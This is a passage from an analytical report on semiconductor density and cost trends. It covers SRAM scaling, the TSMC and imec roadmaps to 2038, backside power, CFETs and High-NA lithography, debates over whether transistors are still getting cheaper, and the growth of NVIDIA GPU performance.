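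| New processes | Logic (mm²) | SRAM (mm²) | Whole die (mm²) | Gain from this process | SRAM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 1.33× | 67% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 1.20× | 80% |
| 3 | 6.25 | 50 | 56.25 | 1.11× | 89% |

Three doublings of logic density, an eightfold improvement, make the chip only 1.78 times as dense. Each doubling helps less than the one before, because logic takes up a shrinking share of the die.

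Designers can avoid some of this by putting less memory on the main die. In 2022 AMD began bonding a separate cache die on top of its processors, which adds memory without enlarging the processor below.

SRAM has also lost its transistor density advantage over logic. At six transistors per bit, a block of memory on N7 had 150 MTr/mm², well above the 91 for the densest logic. On N2 the block has about 229, slightly less than Kurnal's figure of 236 for logic. Adding cache therefore no longer raises a chip's average density where designers use the densest logic cells, though it still does where the logic is loosely packed, as in most fast processors.

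### The smaller cell planned for A14

TSMC now expects the SRAM bit cell to shrink again with A14, which it plans to put into production in 2028. In October 2026, 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) reported that the cell would measure less than 0.017 µm², over 19% below the 0.021 µm² of N5 and N2. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) takes the same limit from the paper TSMC prepared for the IEDM conference in December.

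A 19% smaller SRAM cell allows about 24% more bits in the same area, provided the surrounding circuits shrink in proportion. If logic density rises by 20%, close to TSMC's stated gain for A14, a chip that is half SRAM becomes 9% denser overall with the old memory cell and 22% denser with the new one.

The improvement is large only by recent standards. It would be the first lasting reduction in eight years, and at a gain of 24% every eight years, doubling would take about 26 years.

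## What density gains do the roadmaps promise?

TSMC's plans up to 2029 imply that density will double about every ten or eleven years, roughly three times the doubling time for NVIDIA's GPUs since 2016. The research institute imec, whose roadmap extends further into the future, projects a doubling about every seven years for logic alone. In both plans, transistors shrink very little. The gains come mainly from moving power wiring to the back of the wafer, making logic cells shorter and eventually stacking one transistor on another.

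### TSMC's plans to 2029

The A in the new process names stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, so A16, which follows N2, means "1.6 nm". These names don't correspond to any dimension on the chip either. The dates and gains below come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| Process | Volume production | Stated density gain | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
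| A16 | 2027 | 1.07–1.10× N2P (chip) | Power from the back of the wafer |
| A14 | 2028 | 1.2× N2 (chip), 1.23× N2 (logic) | Second generation of nanosheets |
| A13 | 2029 | about 1.06× A14 | Uniform shrink of A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | "denser" than A16, no figure | A14's transistors with power from the back |

N2P is a refinement of N2. A13 shrinks every dimension of A14 to about 97% of its original size, which agrees with the 6% area saving that TSMC (2026) announced (0.97² = 0.94). Customers can move an A14 design to A13 with little extra work, but the gain is small.

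TSMC now plans a new process every year for phones and other consumer devices, and one every two years for AI chips. A14 and A13 belong to the consumer series, A16 and A12 to the AI series. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2. If so, and if N2P is about as dense as N2, the two series make similar progress in the four years from late 2025:

N2 to A13: 1.2 / 0.94 = 1.28, and 4 × 0.693 / ln(1.28) = 11 years

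N2 to A12: between 1.07 × 1.2 = 1.28 and 1.10 × 1.2 = 1.32, or 10 to 11 years

If density kept doubling every 3.3 years, as it has in NVIDIA's datacenter line since 2016, it would rise 2.3-fold in the same four years. But much of the growth since 2016 came before 2020. TSMC's chip figures for N5 to N2 imply a doubling time of nine to ten years, so the new plans are only slightly slower than the recent pace.

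This could affect GPUs as early as 2028. According to TSMC's figures, A16 is about 1.2 times as dense as N3P, the process used for Rubin. If NVIDIA uses A16 for Feynman, as reports suggest, any larger increase in density would have to come from the chip's design.

Intel's next process, 14A, should start production around late 2028, at about the same time as TSMC's A14, with most of the growth in output following in 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The main technical difference is that Intel plans to print the finest layers with a new kind of lithography machine, which TSMC doesn't plan to use until 2030.

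### Power from the back of the wafer

On most chips, power enters at the top and passes down through all the layers of wiring to reach the transistors. An advanced chip can have 15 or more of these layers (Always Be Curious, *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, 2026). Power wires have to be wide to avoid losing too much voltage, and they take up space that signal wires could use.

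Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* notes that operating voltages have not fallen below 0.7 volts. At that voltage, a chip that draws 1,000 watts needs more than 1,400 amperes.

With backside power delivery, the manufacturer builds the transistors and signal wiring as usual, flips the wafer, thins the silicon and adds the power wiring on the other side. Current then reaches the transistors from below by a much shorter route. The front layers only have to carry signals, so designers can pack cells closer together before the wires run out of room.

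Suppose the wiring is so crowded that cells can fill only 75% of an area. If moving the power wires lets cells fill 82%, density rises by a factor of 82 / 75 ≈ 1.09, even though each cell stays the same size.

A16 is essentially N2P with the power wiring moved, so comparing the two gives a good estimate of what the change achieves. A16 offers 7–10% more density, plus either 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power. TSMC (2024) described the density gain as "up to" 1.10 times for datacenter products, which benefit most because they have complex signal routes and dense power networks. For a phone chip, the benefit may not justify the extra manufacturing steps.

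Intel connects backside power to the contacts of each transistor, while TSMC connects it directly to the two ends of the channel, which saves more area but is harder to make. Intel's 18A already has backside power but is still less dense than TSMC's N2, which doesn't. Manufacturers can gain density by moving the power wires to the back only once, though imec expects them to move some signal wires there too from its A14 generation onwards.

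### imec's roadmap and the size of a cell

imec presented its latest roadmap in May 2026. It describes generic processes, so its A14 is not TSMC's product of that name. For each generation it gives the gate spacing and the cell height, which multiplied together measure how much area a logic cell needs per gate.

| Node | Year | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Height in tracks | Spacing × height (nm²) | Gain |
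|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 6,336 | – |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 5,175 | 1.22× |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 4,116 | 1.26× |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 3,360 | 1.23× |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2,688 | 1.25× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1,950 | 1.38× |

The first step agrees almost exactly with the 1.23-fold logic gain that TSMC states for its own A14. Over the whole period, the area shrinks by a factor of 3.25:

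12 × 0.693 / ln(3.25) = 7.1 years

Gate spacing shrinks by a factor of only 1.23 over those twelve years, and not at all between A10 and A5. Cell height shrinks by a factor of 2.64, which accounts for more than 80% of the density doublings.

Tom's Hardware concludes that the roadmap "essentially redefines what Moore's Law means". On this reading, the measure of progress is the area of a standard cell, because designers place whole cells and not single transistors. This is a reasonable measure of density but not a new one, since Bohr's 2017 formula also starts from cell area. Tom's Hardware also says that shrinking cells prove Moore's law "is still here", which is true only if the law no longer includes the two-year rate.

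The figures also cover only logic. If SRAM and analog circuits did not shrink at all, a chip with TSMC's assumed mix would be only about 1.5 times as dense in 2038 as in 2026. To address this, imec plans to build chips as stacks of tiers in the 2030s, an approach it calls CMOS 2.0. It would reserve the newest process for dense logic and put cache and input/output circuits on tiers made with cheaper processes.

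Some memory would also move into the interposer beneath the dies. The roadmap projects that memory density there will rise from about 40 million bits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 million at A2, the generation after A3, due around 2041. That is a doubling every five years, much faster than SRAM has managed since 2020. The increase would come partly from using embedded DRAM, a different kind of memory.

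### Stacking the two transistors of a logic gate

Logic circuits use two types of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when the voltage on its gate is high, and a p-type conducts when it is low. Circuits combine both types so that one side of the circuit is off whenever the other is on, and little current flows except during switching. Today the two types sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other.

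Two transistors in the space of one might seem to promise twice the density. An example with round numbers shows why the gain is smaller. Suppose a cell is 100 units high, with 25 for each type of transistor, 20 for the gap and 30 for the edges of the cell. Stacking removes one transistor and the gap:

25 + 30 = 55 units, a gain of 1.8

The edges don't shrink, and the signal wires are still above the stack, so the lower transistor needs a vertical connection to them that passes beside the upper one. If this connection takes 30 units, the cell grows to 85 and the gain falls to 1.2.

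To reduce this loss, imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* proposes a double-row cell, in which two rows of stacked transistors share one vertical connection. In the example, each row would then lose only 15 units, for a height of 70 and a gain of 1.4. Power can reach the lower transistor from below, which is probably why imec seems to consider backside power necessary for CFETs.

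imec expects CFETs at A7, its "0.7 nm" node, in about 2033. There the cell height falls from 98 to 80 nm, a gain of 1.23, no more than an ordinary generation of nanosheets provides. Intel has reported a 30–50% shrink of logic circuits in its own CFET experiments, which is a gain of 1.4 to 2. imec's cells come close to half their A10 height only at A3, its "0.3 nm" node, in 2038.

SRAM also can't get the full benefit of stacking, because its six-transistor cell usually contains four n-type transistors and only two p-type, which leaves two n-type transistors with nothing to pair with. At best, the cell needs four positions instead of six, giving 1.5 times the density. That would still be a large improvement on SRAM's progress over the past few years.

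Manufacturers may not need CFETs by 2033. imec plans to extend nanosheets to A10 with the "outer wall forksheet", a design with insulating walls that let neighbouring transistors sit closer together. Tom's Hardware thinks some manufacturers may postpone the switch to CFETs because the gate spacing is the same at A7 as at A10. The technology is also at an early stage. TSMC has demonstrated a CFET test circuit with about 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

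### High-NA lithography and large GPUs

Shorter cells need finer wires. imec's roadmap reduces the closest wire spacing from 22 nm at N2 to between 12 and 16 nm at A3, and standard EUV machines can't print that in one exposure. High-NA machines use the same 13.5 nm light but have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, so the theoretical minimum falls from about 20 nm to:

13.5 / (2 × 0.55) = 12.3 nm

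In practice they can print lines 8 nm wide, or a spacing of about 16 nm, where standard EUV machines manage 13 nm lines.

The finer image covers only half the area. High-NA optics still shrink the mask's pattern fourfold in one direction but eightfold in the other, which cuts the usual 33 mm side of the exposure to 16.5 mm:

26 × 16.5 = 429 mm²

A die of 830 mm², like those in NVIDIA's largest GPUs, no longer fits in a single High-NA exposure. The manufacturer could print each High-NA layer in two exposures and align the wires across the seam, a technique called stitching. The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* points out that stitching slows production and puts yield at risk along the seam. The manufacturer could instead make smaller dies, but a GPU with as much silicon as Rubin would then need four computing dies of about 415 mm² and more difficult packaging.

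A larger mask would restore the full exposure area. In September 2026 TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the High-NA machines, launched an effort to replace the 6-inch mask with a 12-inch one. ASML expects the change to make the machines 40% more productive. TSMC (2026) targets a pilot line in 2031 and production in 2033. But TSMC intends to start using High-NA machines in volume in 2030, probably for a process called A10 or A11, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. For about three years, designers of very large dies would therefore have to accept stitching, use smaller dies or stay on an older process.

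Intel already uses High-NA for some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors, which are small enough to avoid the problem. ASML (2026) reports that these layers perform at least as well as comparable ones printed on standard EUV machines. This is good evidence that the High-NA machines work in a factory, but not yet that they increase density, since standard EUV machines can evidently print the same layers.

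TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, denied in October 2026 that adopting High-NA machines later than competitors was a disadvantage. He said that by 2030 the technology would be mature and its cost suitable for volume production (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC's plans partly support him, because A14, A13 and A12 all gain density without High-NA. But those gains are small, and Intel has yet to show that High-NA can deliver larger ones.

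### Channels a few atoms thick

Gate spacing stops shrinking on imec's roadmap largely because a shorter gate loses control of a silicon channel. A thinner channel is easier to control, but silicon conducts poorly when it is only a few atoms thick. Some materials, called two-dimensional materials, naturally form sheets that thin and still conduct well, so they could allow shorter gates without more leakage.

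In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC presented transistors of this kind made on 300 mm wafers, the size that advanced factories use. The n-type transistors had molybdenum disulfide channels, and the p-type had channels of tungsten disulfide or tungsten diselenide (Semiconductor Today, *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route*, 2026). The gates were 50 nm apart. Luke James's *Post-silicon era gets closer* (2026) adds that EUV printed gates as short as 28 nm and that 94% of the devices worked.

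The achievement is in manufacturing, since the group made both types at a realistic spacing with standard production tools. It brings no gain in density yet. The 50 nm spacing is slightly wider than on N2, and 28 nm is long for a gate. The yield is also far too low for a product. If each transistor works 94% of the time, a circuit of just 100 transistors works with a probability of:

0.94^100 = 0.2%

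A GPU die has more than a hundred billion transistors. imec places two-dimensional channels at the end of its roadmap, after two earlier forms of CFET, which suggests that no product will arrive before about 2040.

### How older roadmaps turned out

A slide that circulated in December 2019 showed Intel returning to a two-year cycle, from 10 nm in 2019 to 3 nm in 2025 and 1.4 nm in 2029 (PC Games Hardware, *Intel wieder mit 2-Jahres-Zyklus*, 2019). Judged by node names alone, the forecast has held up well. Intel began producing 18A, nominally 1.8 nm, in 2025, and 14A is due at about the time the slide gave for 1.4 nm.

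TechPowerUp listed a supposed density of 1,600 MTr/mm² for Intel's 1.4 nm process. This is almost exactly four doublings of the 100.8 MTr/mm² that Intel stated for its 10 nm process, so it may be someone's extrapolation and not an Intel target. At that rate, a doubling every 2.5 years, density would have reached about 530 MTr/mm² in 2025. Estimates for 18A range from 184 to 238 MTr/mm², less than half that figure. 14A would have to be seven to nine times as dense as 18A to reach 1,600 MTr/mm².

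imec's dates have slipped too. In 2024 its roadmap still had A2 arriving in 2036, as van Gerven's *CMOS goes 3D* (2024) reported. A later version moved it to 2039, according to PC Gamer, and the 2026 version to about 2041. The end of the roadmap has thus receded by five years in two. Counting back from 2036 in two-year steps puts N2 in 2024 and A14 in 2026. N2 actually entered volume production in late 2025, and A14 is now due in 2028.

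Forecasts of particular technologies have been more reliable. imec predicted a High-NA prototype in 2023 and volume use in 2025 or 2026. ASML shipped its first High-NA machine to Intel in December 2023, and Intel was using High-NA in volume production by 2026, but TSMC will be at least four years behind the forecast.

TSMC's near-term plans have also held up fairly well. In 2024 it planned A16 for 2026, and it now says the process will be ready in 2026 but customers will start volume production in 2027. The promised density gain has barely changed. TSMC can still overstate its gains, as it did for N5.

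The 2024 version of imec's longer roadmap put A2 twelve years after N2, counting two years per step, and the current version puts it fifteen years after. If further delays stretched the path from N2 to A3 by the same proportion, logic density would double about every nine years instead of every seven.

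## Are transistors still getting cheaper?

A transistor on TSMC's N2 process probably costs more than one on N3E, the process before it. N2 fits about 15% more circuitry into the same area, but press estimates put the price of a wafer about 50% higher. Before that, transistors had been getting cheaper for roughly five decades, though much more slowly after about 2011. Analysts disagree about when the decline ended. Foundries keep their wafer prices secret, and "cost" can mean what a factory spends, what it charges, or what a customer pays including the cost of designing the chip.

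Moore's 1965 argument was about cost, and he still described it that way fifty years later. *Moore’s Law* (Holt, 2016) quotes him as saying that integrated circuits "were the road to less-expensive electronics".

### From wafer price to transistor cost

The calculation needs only three numbers:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (good dies per wafer × transistors per die)

For decades, rising wafer prices had little effect on the cost of a transistor. Flamm (2021) explains in *Measuring Moore's Law* that each new process made wafers more expensive, but occasional moves to larger wafers brought the cost per square millimetre back down. With that cost nearly constant and density doubling every three years, transistors became 21% cheaper each year. When new processes began to arrive every two years in the 1990s, the annual decline rose to almost 30%. The last move to a larger wafer, 300 mm,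 came around 2002. Intel had expected 450 mm wafers about ten years later, but they never arrived.

The table shows what a billion transistors would cost if logic at peak density covered a whole 300 mm wafer, which has an area of about 70,700 mm², and every die worked. The wafer prices and the density for 28 nm are estimates from the website Live in the Future. The other densities are the estimates already given for TSMC's processes.

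| Process | Wafer price (estimate) | Peak density (MTr/mm²) | Cost per billion transistors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 | 15.3 | $2.77 | – |
| N16 | $4,600 | 29 | $2.24 | −19% |
| N7 | $10,000 | 91 | $1.55 | −31% |
| N5 | $16,000 | 138 | $1.64 | +6% |
| N3E | $20,000 | 216 | $1.31 | −20% |
| N2 | $30,000 | 236 | $1.80 | +37% |

From 28 nm to N3E, the cost per transistor roughly halved in twelve years, a decline of about 6% a year. Live in the Future uses higher densities from N5 onwards, including 171 MTr/mm² for N5, which is inconsistent with Apple's first N5 chip. With those densities, the cost falls at every step until N3 and then rises by 22% at N2. TSMC's figure of 15% more density implies a rise of 30% (1.5 / 1.15). An N2 wafer would have to sell for about $23,000 to keep the cost unchanged.

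Real GPUs cost more per transistor because they are less dense and many dies fail. About 62 dies of 830 mm² fit on a wafer. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44% of them work, which leaves 27. For Rubin, this gives:

$20,000 / (27 × 168 billion) = $4.41 per billion transistors

| Die | Process | Wafer price (estimate) | Transistors (billions) | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
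| GA100 | N7 | $10,000 | 54.2 | $6.83 |
| GH100 | 4N | $16,000 | 80 | $7.41 |
| Blackwell | 4NP | $16,000 | 104 | $5.70 |
| Rubin | N3P | $20,000 | 168 | $4.41 |

By this estimate, NVIDIA's transistors were still getting cheaper in 2026, partly because of chip design. Blackwell's denser layout cut the cost per transistor by 23% with no change in the wafer price.

The results are very sensitive to yield. If spare units raised the share of usable dies to 72%, Rubin's figure would drop to about $2.65. If only 34% of Rubin's dies worked while Blackwell stayed at 44%, Rubin's advantage would disappear. An error in the wafer price matters less, because it changes the result only in proportion.

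Transistors look likely to become much more expensive at A16, TSMC's next step. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, citing China Times, reports that TSMC may charge up to $45,000 for an A16 wafer. At that price, a die with 1.2 times as many transistors as Rubin's would cost about $8.25 per billion transistors, nearly twice as much as Rubin's. Using a proprietary model of a large AI die, Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, similarly estimates that the cost per billion transistors rises from about $5.40 at N5 to roughly $11 at A16, but is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures.

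### Hutcheson's case that the decline has ended

Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, had defended Moore's law for more than 40 years. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, stopped defending it because increasingly complex processes now raise the cost of a given area of wafer faster than density rises. The price estimates for N2 and A16 support his claim.

An earlier example of his is less convincing. Hutcheson, in *Moore’s Law broken?*, supposes that inflation runs at 4% a year, or 8.2% over two years, and that density grows by only 7% in that time. If wafer costs merely keep up with inflation, then:

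1.082 / 1.07 = 1.011

Each transistor costs 1.1% more in dollars, but other prices have risen by 8.2%, so it is 6.5% cheaper in real terms. The example contradicts Moore's law only if the law is about prices unadjusted for inflation. Hutcheson considers the 8.2% figure optimistic because it leaves out the growing complexity of the process, and an increase of 50%, as reported for N2, would be too large for an inflation adjustment to offset.

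Hutcheson also recalls that Moore, in the 1990s, expected the law to fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30%, presumably with each generation. This is a stricter test than whether transistors get cheaper at all, because a 30% increase still makes them 35% cheaper when density doubles. For example, Live in the Future estimates that wafers became 67% more expensive between TSMC's 10 nm process and N7, yet the cost per transistor fell by 12%.

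### Where the 28 nm claim came from

Many accounts say transistors stopped getting cheaper in about 2011, when 28 nm chips entered production. The claim goes back at least to March 2012 and began as a forecast. Handel Jones, who runs the consultancy IBS, predicted in *Feature dimension reduction slowdown* (2012) that a logic gate would probably cost more at 20 nm than at 28 nm. He extended the warning to 16 and 14 nm in *FinFETs Not the Best Silicon Road* (2014). A week later, in *20nm Dilemma Explained* (2014), he used IBS's cost figures to recommend FD-SOI, a rival technology built on a different kind of wafer.

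Zvi Or-Bach (2014) summed up the forecast by calling 28 nm the last node of Moore's law. He ran MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking layers of transistors as an alternative to shrinking them. He relied on other people's charts, including wafer prices from NVIDIA, lithography costs from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries and calculations from IBS.

His best argument concerned memory. He cited figures in which logic became up to four times as dense between 28 nm and 16/14 nm, but SRAM only 1.1 times. A typical chip was about 65% SRAM and 10% input/output and analog circuits. If those last circuits don't shrink at all, a chip that covered 100 mm² at 28 nm would need:

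65 / 1.1 + 25 / 4 + 10 = 75 mm²

Its density rises by a third, but wafers cost about 53% more in the estimates above, so each transistor costs 15% more. The density of NVIDIA's large GPUs rose 1.9-fold from GM200 at 28 nm to GP100 at 16 nm, which makes each transistor about 19% cheaper, using the same wafer price estimates and assuming equal yields. Whether the claim is true could therefore depend on the chip.

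Handel Jones soon softened his forecast that gate costs would permanently stop falling at 28 nm. In *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs* (June 2015), he expected gate costs to follow a different pattern at 10 nm. In a white paper that August, *Semiconductor Industry from 2015 to 2025*, he still considered 16/14 nm expensive compared with 10/7 nm, and wrote that gate costs no longer necessarily fell with each shrink.

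Milind Shah of Google repeated the strong version of the claim in 2023, telling a conference that the cost per transistor had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat", according to Or-Bach. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* says Shah's chart showed the cost of 100 million transistors staying level or rising since 28 nm. Neither account gives the wafer prices, yields or mix of circuits behind his figures. Peak-density logic on N7 would cost as much per transistor as at 28 nm only if an N7 wafer sold for almost $18,000, far above the $10,000 estimate. That gap is too large to be explained by errors in the wafer price estimates, so the chart probably assumes a different kind of chip or counts other costs.

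### Design and mask costs

Such costs include chip design and masks, which come before production begins. Flamm finds IBS's chart compatible with a 2015 chart of GlobalFoundries' manufacturing costs because IBS probably included design and masks. Masks are the plates that carry the circuit pattern, and each new chip needs its own set. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. Designing an advanced chip cost about $270 million at 16/14 nm.

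If design and masks together cost $284 million, they add $56,800 to the cost of each wafer when spread over 5,000 wafers, more than twelve times the estimated price of an N16 wafer. Spread over 500,000 wafers, they add only $568 to each. A chart on the website of Cadence, which makes chip-design software, shows the same effect. The cost per transistor falls considerably with each process for a product that sells 100 million units, but much less for one that sells 300,000.

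This part of the dispute is about whether the cost of a transistor should include fixed costs. If it does, the same process can make transistors cheaper for a phone maker and more expensive for a company with a niche product. Still, large customers also complained about costs. Flamm attributes NVIDIA's and AMD's decision to skip 20 nm to these cost trends. Skipping it helps explain why NVIDIA's transistor density stalled between 2012 and 2016.

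### Intel's cost figures

Manufacturers have disagreed too. In 2015 Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that transistors cost more at 14 nm and would keep getting more expensive, while Intel maintained that its cost per transistor was falling as fast as ever. Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing, acknowledged that the cost per area was rising faster than before but argued that density was rising faster still.

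In Intel's 2015 figures, the cost of processing a square millimetre rose 2.5-fold between the 130 nm and 14 nm processes, while density rose about 23-fold, so the cost per transistor fell by 89%. Flamm was cautious about these figures, partly because Intel had shown in 2012 that the cost per transistor fell by 89% between 90 nm and 22 nm alone, but the 2015 version put that drop at 74%. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from the density of its finished chips to a theoretical one. The area per transistor also shrank by exactly 38% at each of five successive steps, which looks more like an assumed trend than a series of measurements.

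Finished chips offer a partial check. Intel's desktop processors became 5.2 times as dense between 45 nm in 2008 and 14 nm in 2015, while its stated cost per area rose 1.74-fold:

1.74 / 5.2 = 0.33

The cost per transistor fell by two thirds, almost exactly matching Intel's 2015 figures for those processes. The wafer costs still come from Intel, but the density gain was real, so transistors probably kept getting cheaper for Intel after other companies reported a stall. High volumes helped, since Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year.

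The trend then slowed at Intel too. The company expected transistors to cost 41% less at 10 nm than at 14 nm. If the 10 nm process had arrived in 2017 as planned, their cost would have fallen by 21% a year. It arrived in 2019, and Flamm calculates that the delay alone cut the rate to 9.7% a year.

### What economists' price studies measure

Economists usually study prices, because companies rarely disclose costs. A quality-adjusted index estimates how much a price would have changed if the product had stayed the same. One common method, hedonic regression, estimates what buyers pay for features such as clock speed and core count, and treats any price change those features don't explain as a true price change.

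By this method, Flamm found that list prices for Intel's desktop processors fell by about 50% a year from late 2001 to early 2004, but by only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, reject the idea of a slowdown. They point out that Intel largely stopped cutting the list prices of older chips, which could hide discounts to large buyers. They used only prices from each chip's first year, measured quality by benchmark scores, and found that prices fell by about 42% a year in both 2000–2004 and 2009–2013.

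Flamm objects that benchmark scores leave out features that also affect a chip's price. He cites a 2017 study by Sawyer and So that also used only early prices but added those features, and found far smaller price declines after 2009. Retail prices, which buyers actually paid, also fell more slowly after 2004. Flamm's argument is stronger, but neither index measures the cost of a transistor. Intel set out to raise its profit margins after 2010, when AMD was a weak competitor, so its prices could stop falling even while its costs kept going down.

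Flamm reports a more relevant measure, an index of foundry wafer prices by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 16% in 2005 and 8% in 2010, but the data end that year, just before the 28 nm claim could be tested.

### What a wafer costs the foundry

A wafer price also includes the foundry's profit. If a wafer costs $12,000 to make, a gross margin of 50% gives a price of $24,000 and a margin of 60% gives $30,000. At the higher margin, the customer pays 25% more per transistor even though the manufacturing cost is the same. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki cites media reports that TSMC would raise prices on its existing advanced processes by 5–10% from 2026, which would raise the price per transistor in the same way.

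Higher margins probably don't explain the whole increase, because factories have become much more expensive. Bajarin estimates that the capacity to make 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. If the equipment is used for five years, that is:

N5: $16 billion / 3 million wafers = $5,300 per wafer

N2: $29 billion / 3 million wafers = $9,700 per wafer

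Capital cost per wafer has risen by about 80%, while TSMC's chip figures imply that density has risen by only about 50%. Capital cost per transistor has therefore risen by roughly 20%. This suggests that transistors have become more expensive to make as well as to buy, although this estimate leaves out labour, materials and electricity.

### TSMC's reluctance to buy High-NA machines

TSMC has given cost as a reason to put off High-NA lithography. *TSMC skips high-NA for A14* (van Gerven, 2025) quotes TSMC's Kevin Zhang as saying that the company tries to limit the number of extra masks in each generation to keep its processes cost-efficient. In April 2026, when TSMC announced that A13 would not need High-NA machines either, Zhang called them "very, very expensive", according to The Edge Singapore. *Behind TSMC’s High-NA EUV Deferral* (TrendForce, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that each machine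 costs around $400 million, roughly double the price of a current EUV machine.

In *The New Intel Trinity. Hi-NA too expensive?*, Hutcheson (2026) doubts that price is the real reason TSMC is holding off on High-NA. When a layer needs two exposures on a standard machine, a factory needs two standard machines, at $200 million each, to do the work of one High-NA machine, so the cost is about the same. Memory chip makers are adopting High-NA even though they are especially sensitive to cost. Hutcheson thinks TSMC is waiting for larger masks because its AI customers don't want to split their large dies across two exposures.

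The equal-cost argument applies only to layers that would otherwise need two exposures. For a layer that a standard machine can print in one exposure, High-NA costs twice as much and adds nothing. Mask size can't be the full explanation either, because TSMC plans to start using High-NA in 2030, about three years before it expects to have the larger masks in production. Cost and mask size probably both matter.

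### Launch prices of NVIDIA's GPUs

GPU prices have risen even though each GPU's transistors have become cheaper. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the launch price of each year's best-performing datacenter GPU rose by 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, without adjusting for inflation. At that rate, prices doubled every 3.4 years and rose about 40-fold over the period. The price data are patchy because the group could include only GPUs with a published price, and they had to estimate the price of the latest, the B300, from that of a system containing several B300s.

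Over roughly the same period, the number of transistors grew about 300-fold, from 681 million in G80 to 208 billion in Blackwell. The price per transistor therefore fell by almost 90%, or about 11% a year.

Neither trend is a good guide to the cost of making a transistor, because a GPU's price also covers memory, packaging, research and software, and depends on what buyers will pay when supply is short. By the estimates above, Rubin's two computing dies use only about $1,500 worth of processed wafer. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs at about 75%. At that margin, the price is four times the cost of production, compared with two and a half times at 60%. Raising the margin from 60% to 75% would therefore raise the price of a GPU by 60%, even if its transistors cost the same to make.

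## How has GPU performance grown faster than density?

Between 2007 and 2025, the peak performance of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs doubled about every 1.4 years. Density has doubled only about every 3.3 years since 2016. Extra silicon explains part of the gap. Most of the rest comes from storing numbers in fewer bits and from circuits designed for matrix arithmetic, which is the main work of a neural network. NVIDIA can't repeat most of these changes indefinitely, and its fastest GPUs now draw more than six times as much power as in 2007.

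### The MIT study

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs and fitted an exponential curve to each quantity. They measured performance in TFLOPS, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second, for 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers, which are more precise the more bits they have.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 62% | 1.43 years |
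| 32-bit performance | 51% | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit performance | 20–40% | 2.05–3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |

The range for 64-bit performance gives separate figures for GPUs with many 64-bit units and GPUs with few. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a GPU can read data from the memory beside it, has grown slowly, which limits how much of the extra arithmetic programs can use. The C870 of 2007 could perform about 4.5 operations for each byte it read. The B300 of 2025 can perform about 290, so a program has to reuse each byte 65 times as often to use the chip's full speed.

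Memory bandwidth limits the speed of some programs, such as a language model generating text for a single user. For each new token (a word or part of one), the GPU has to read all the weights (numbers the model learned in training) that the token requires. If those weights take up 100 GB, the B300's bandwidth of 7.7 TB/s allows at most 77 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

The performance figures are theoretical peaks that assume a boost clock speed a GPU can sustain only briefly, and real programs may never reach them. The study uses 32-bit figures in place of 16-bit ones for chips from before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware. This is reasonable because those chips gained no speed from shorter numbers, but it counts the switch to 16 bits as a doubling of performance. Without this switch, the doubling time from the C870 to the B300 would be 1.5 years instead of 1.4.

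### Why Epoch AI finds slower growth

The research group Epoch AI reports that 16-bit performance grew by only 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Its database covers more than 170 devices from many companies, including gaming GPUs. It lists tensor cores, the circuits for matrix calculations that NVIDIA introduced in 2017, separately from a GPU's ordinary arithmetic units.

NVIDIA's P100 reached 21 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision in 2016. A year later, the V100 reached 31 on its ordinary units and about 120 on its tensor cores. Epoch AI puts the 31 in one series and the 120 in another, so neither trend includes the nearly sixfold jump from 21 to 120. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because both kinds of circuit compete for the same space on the chip.

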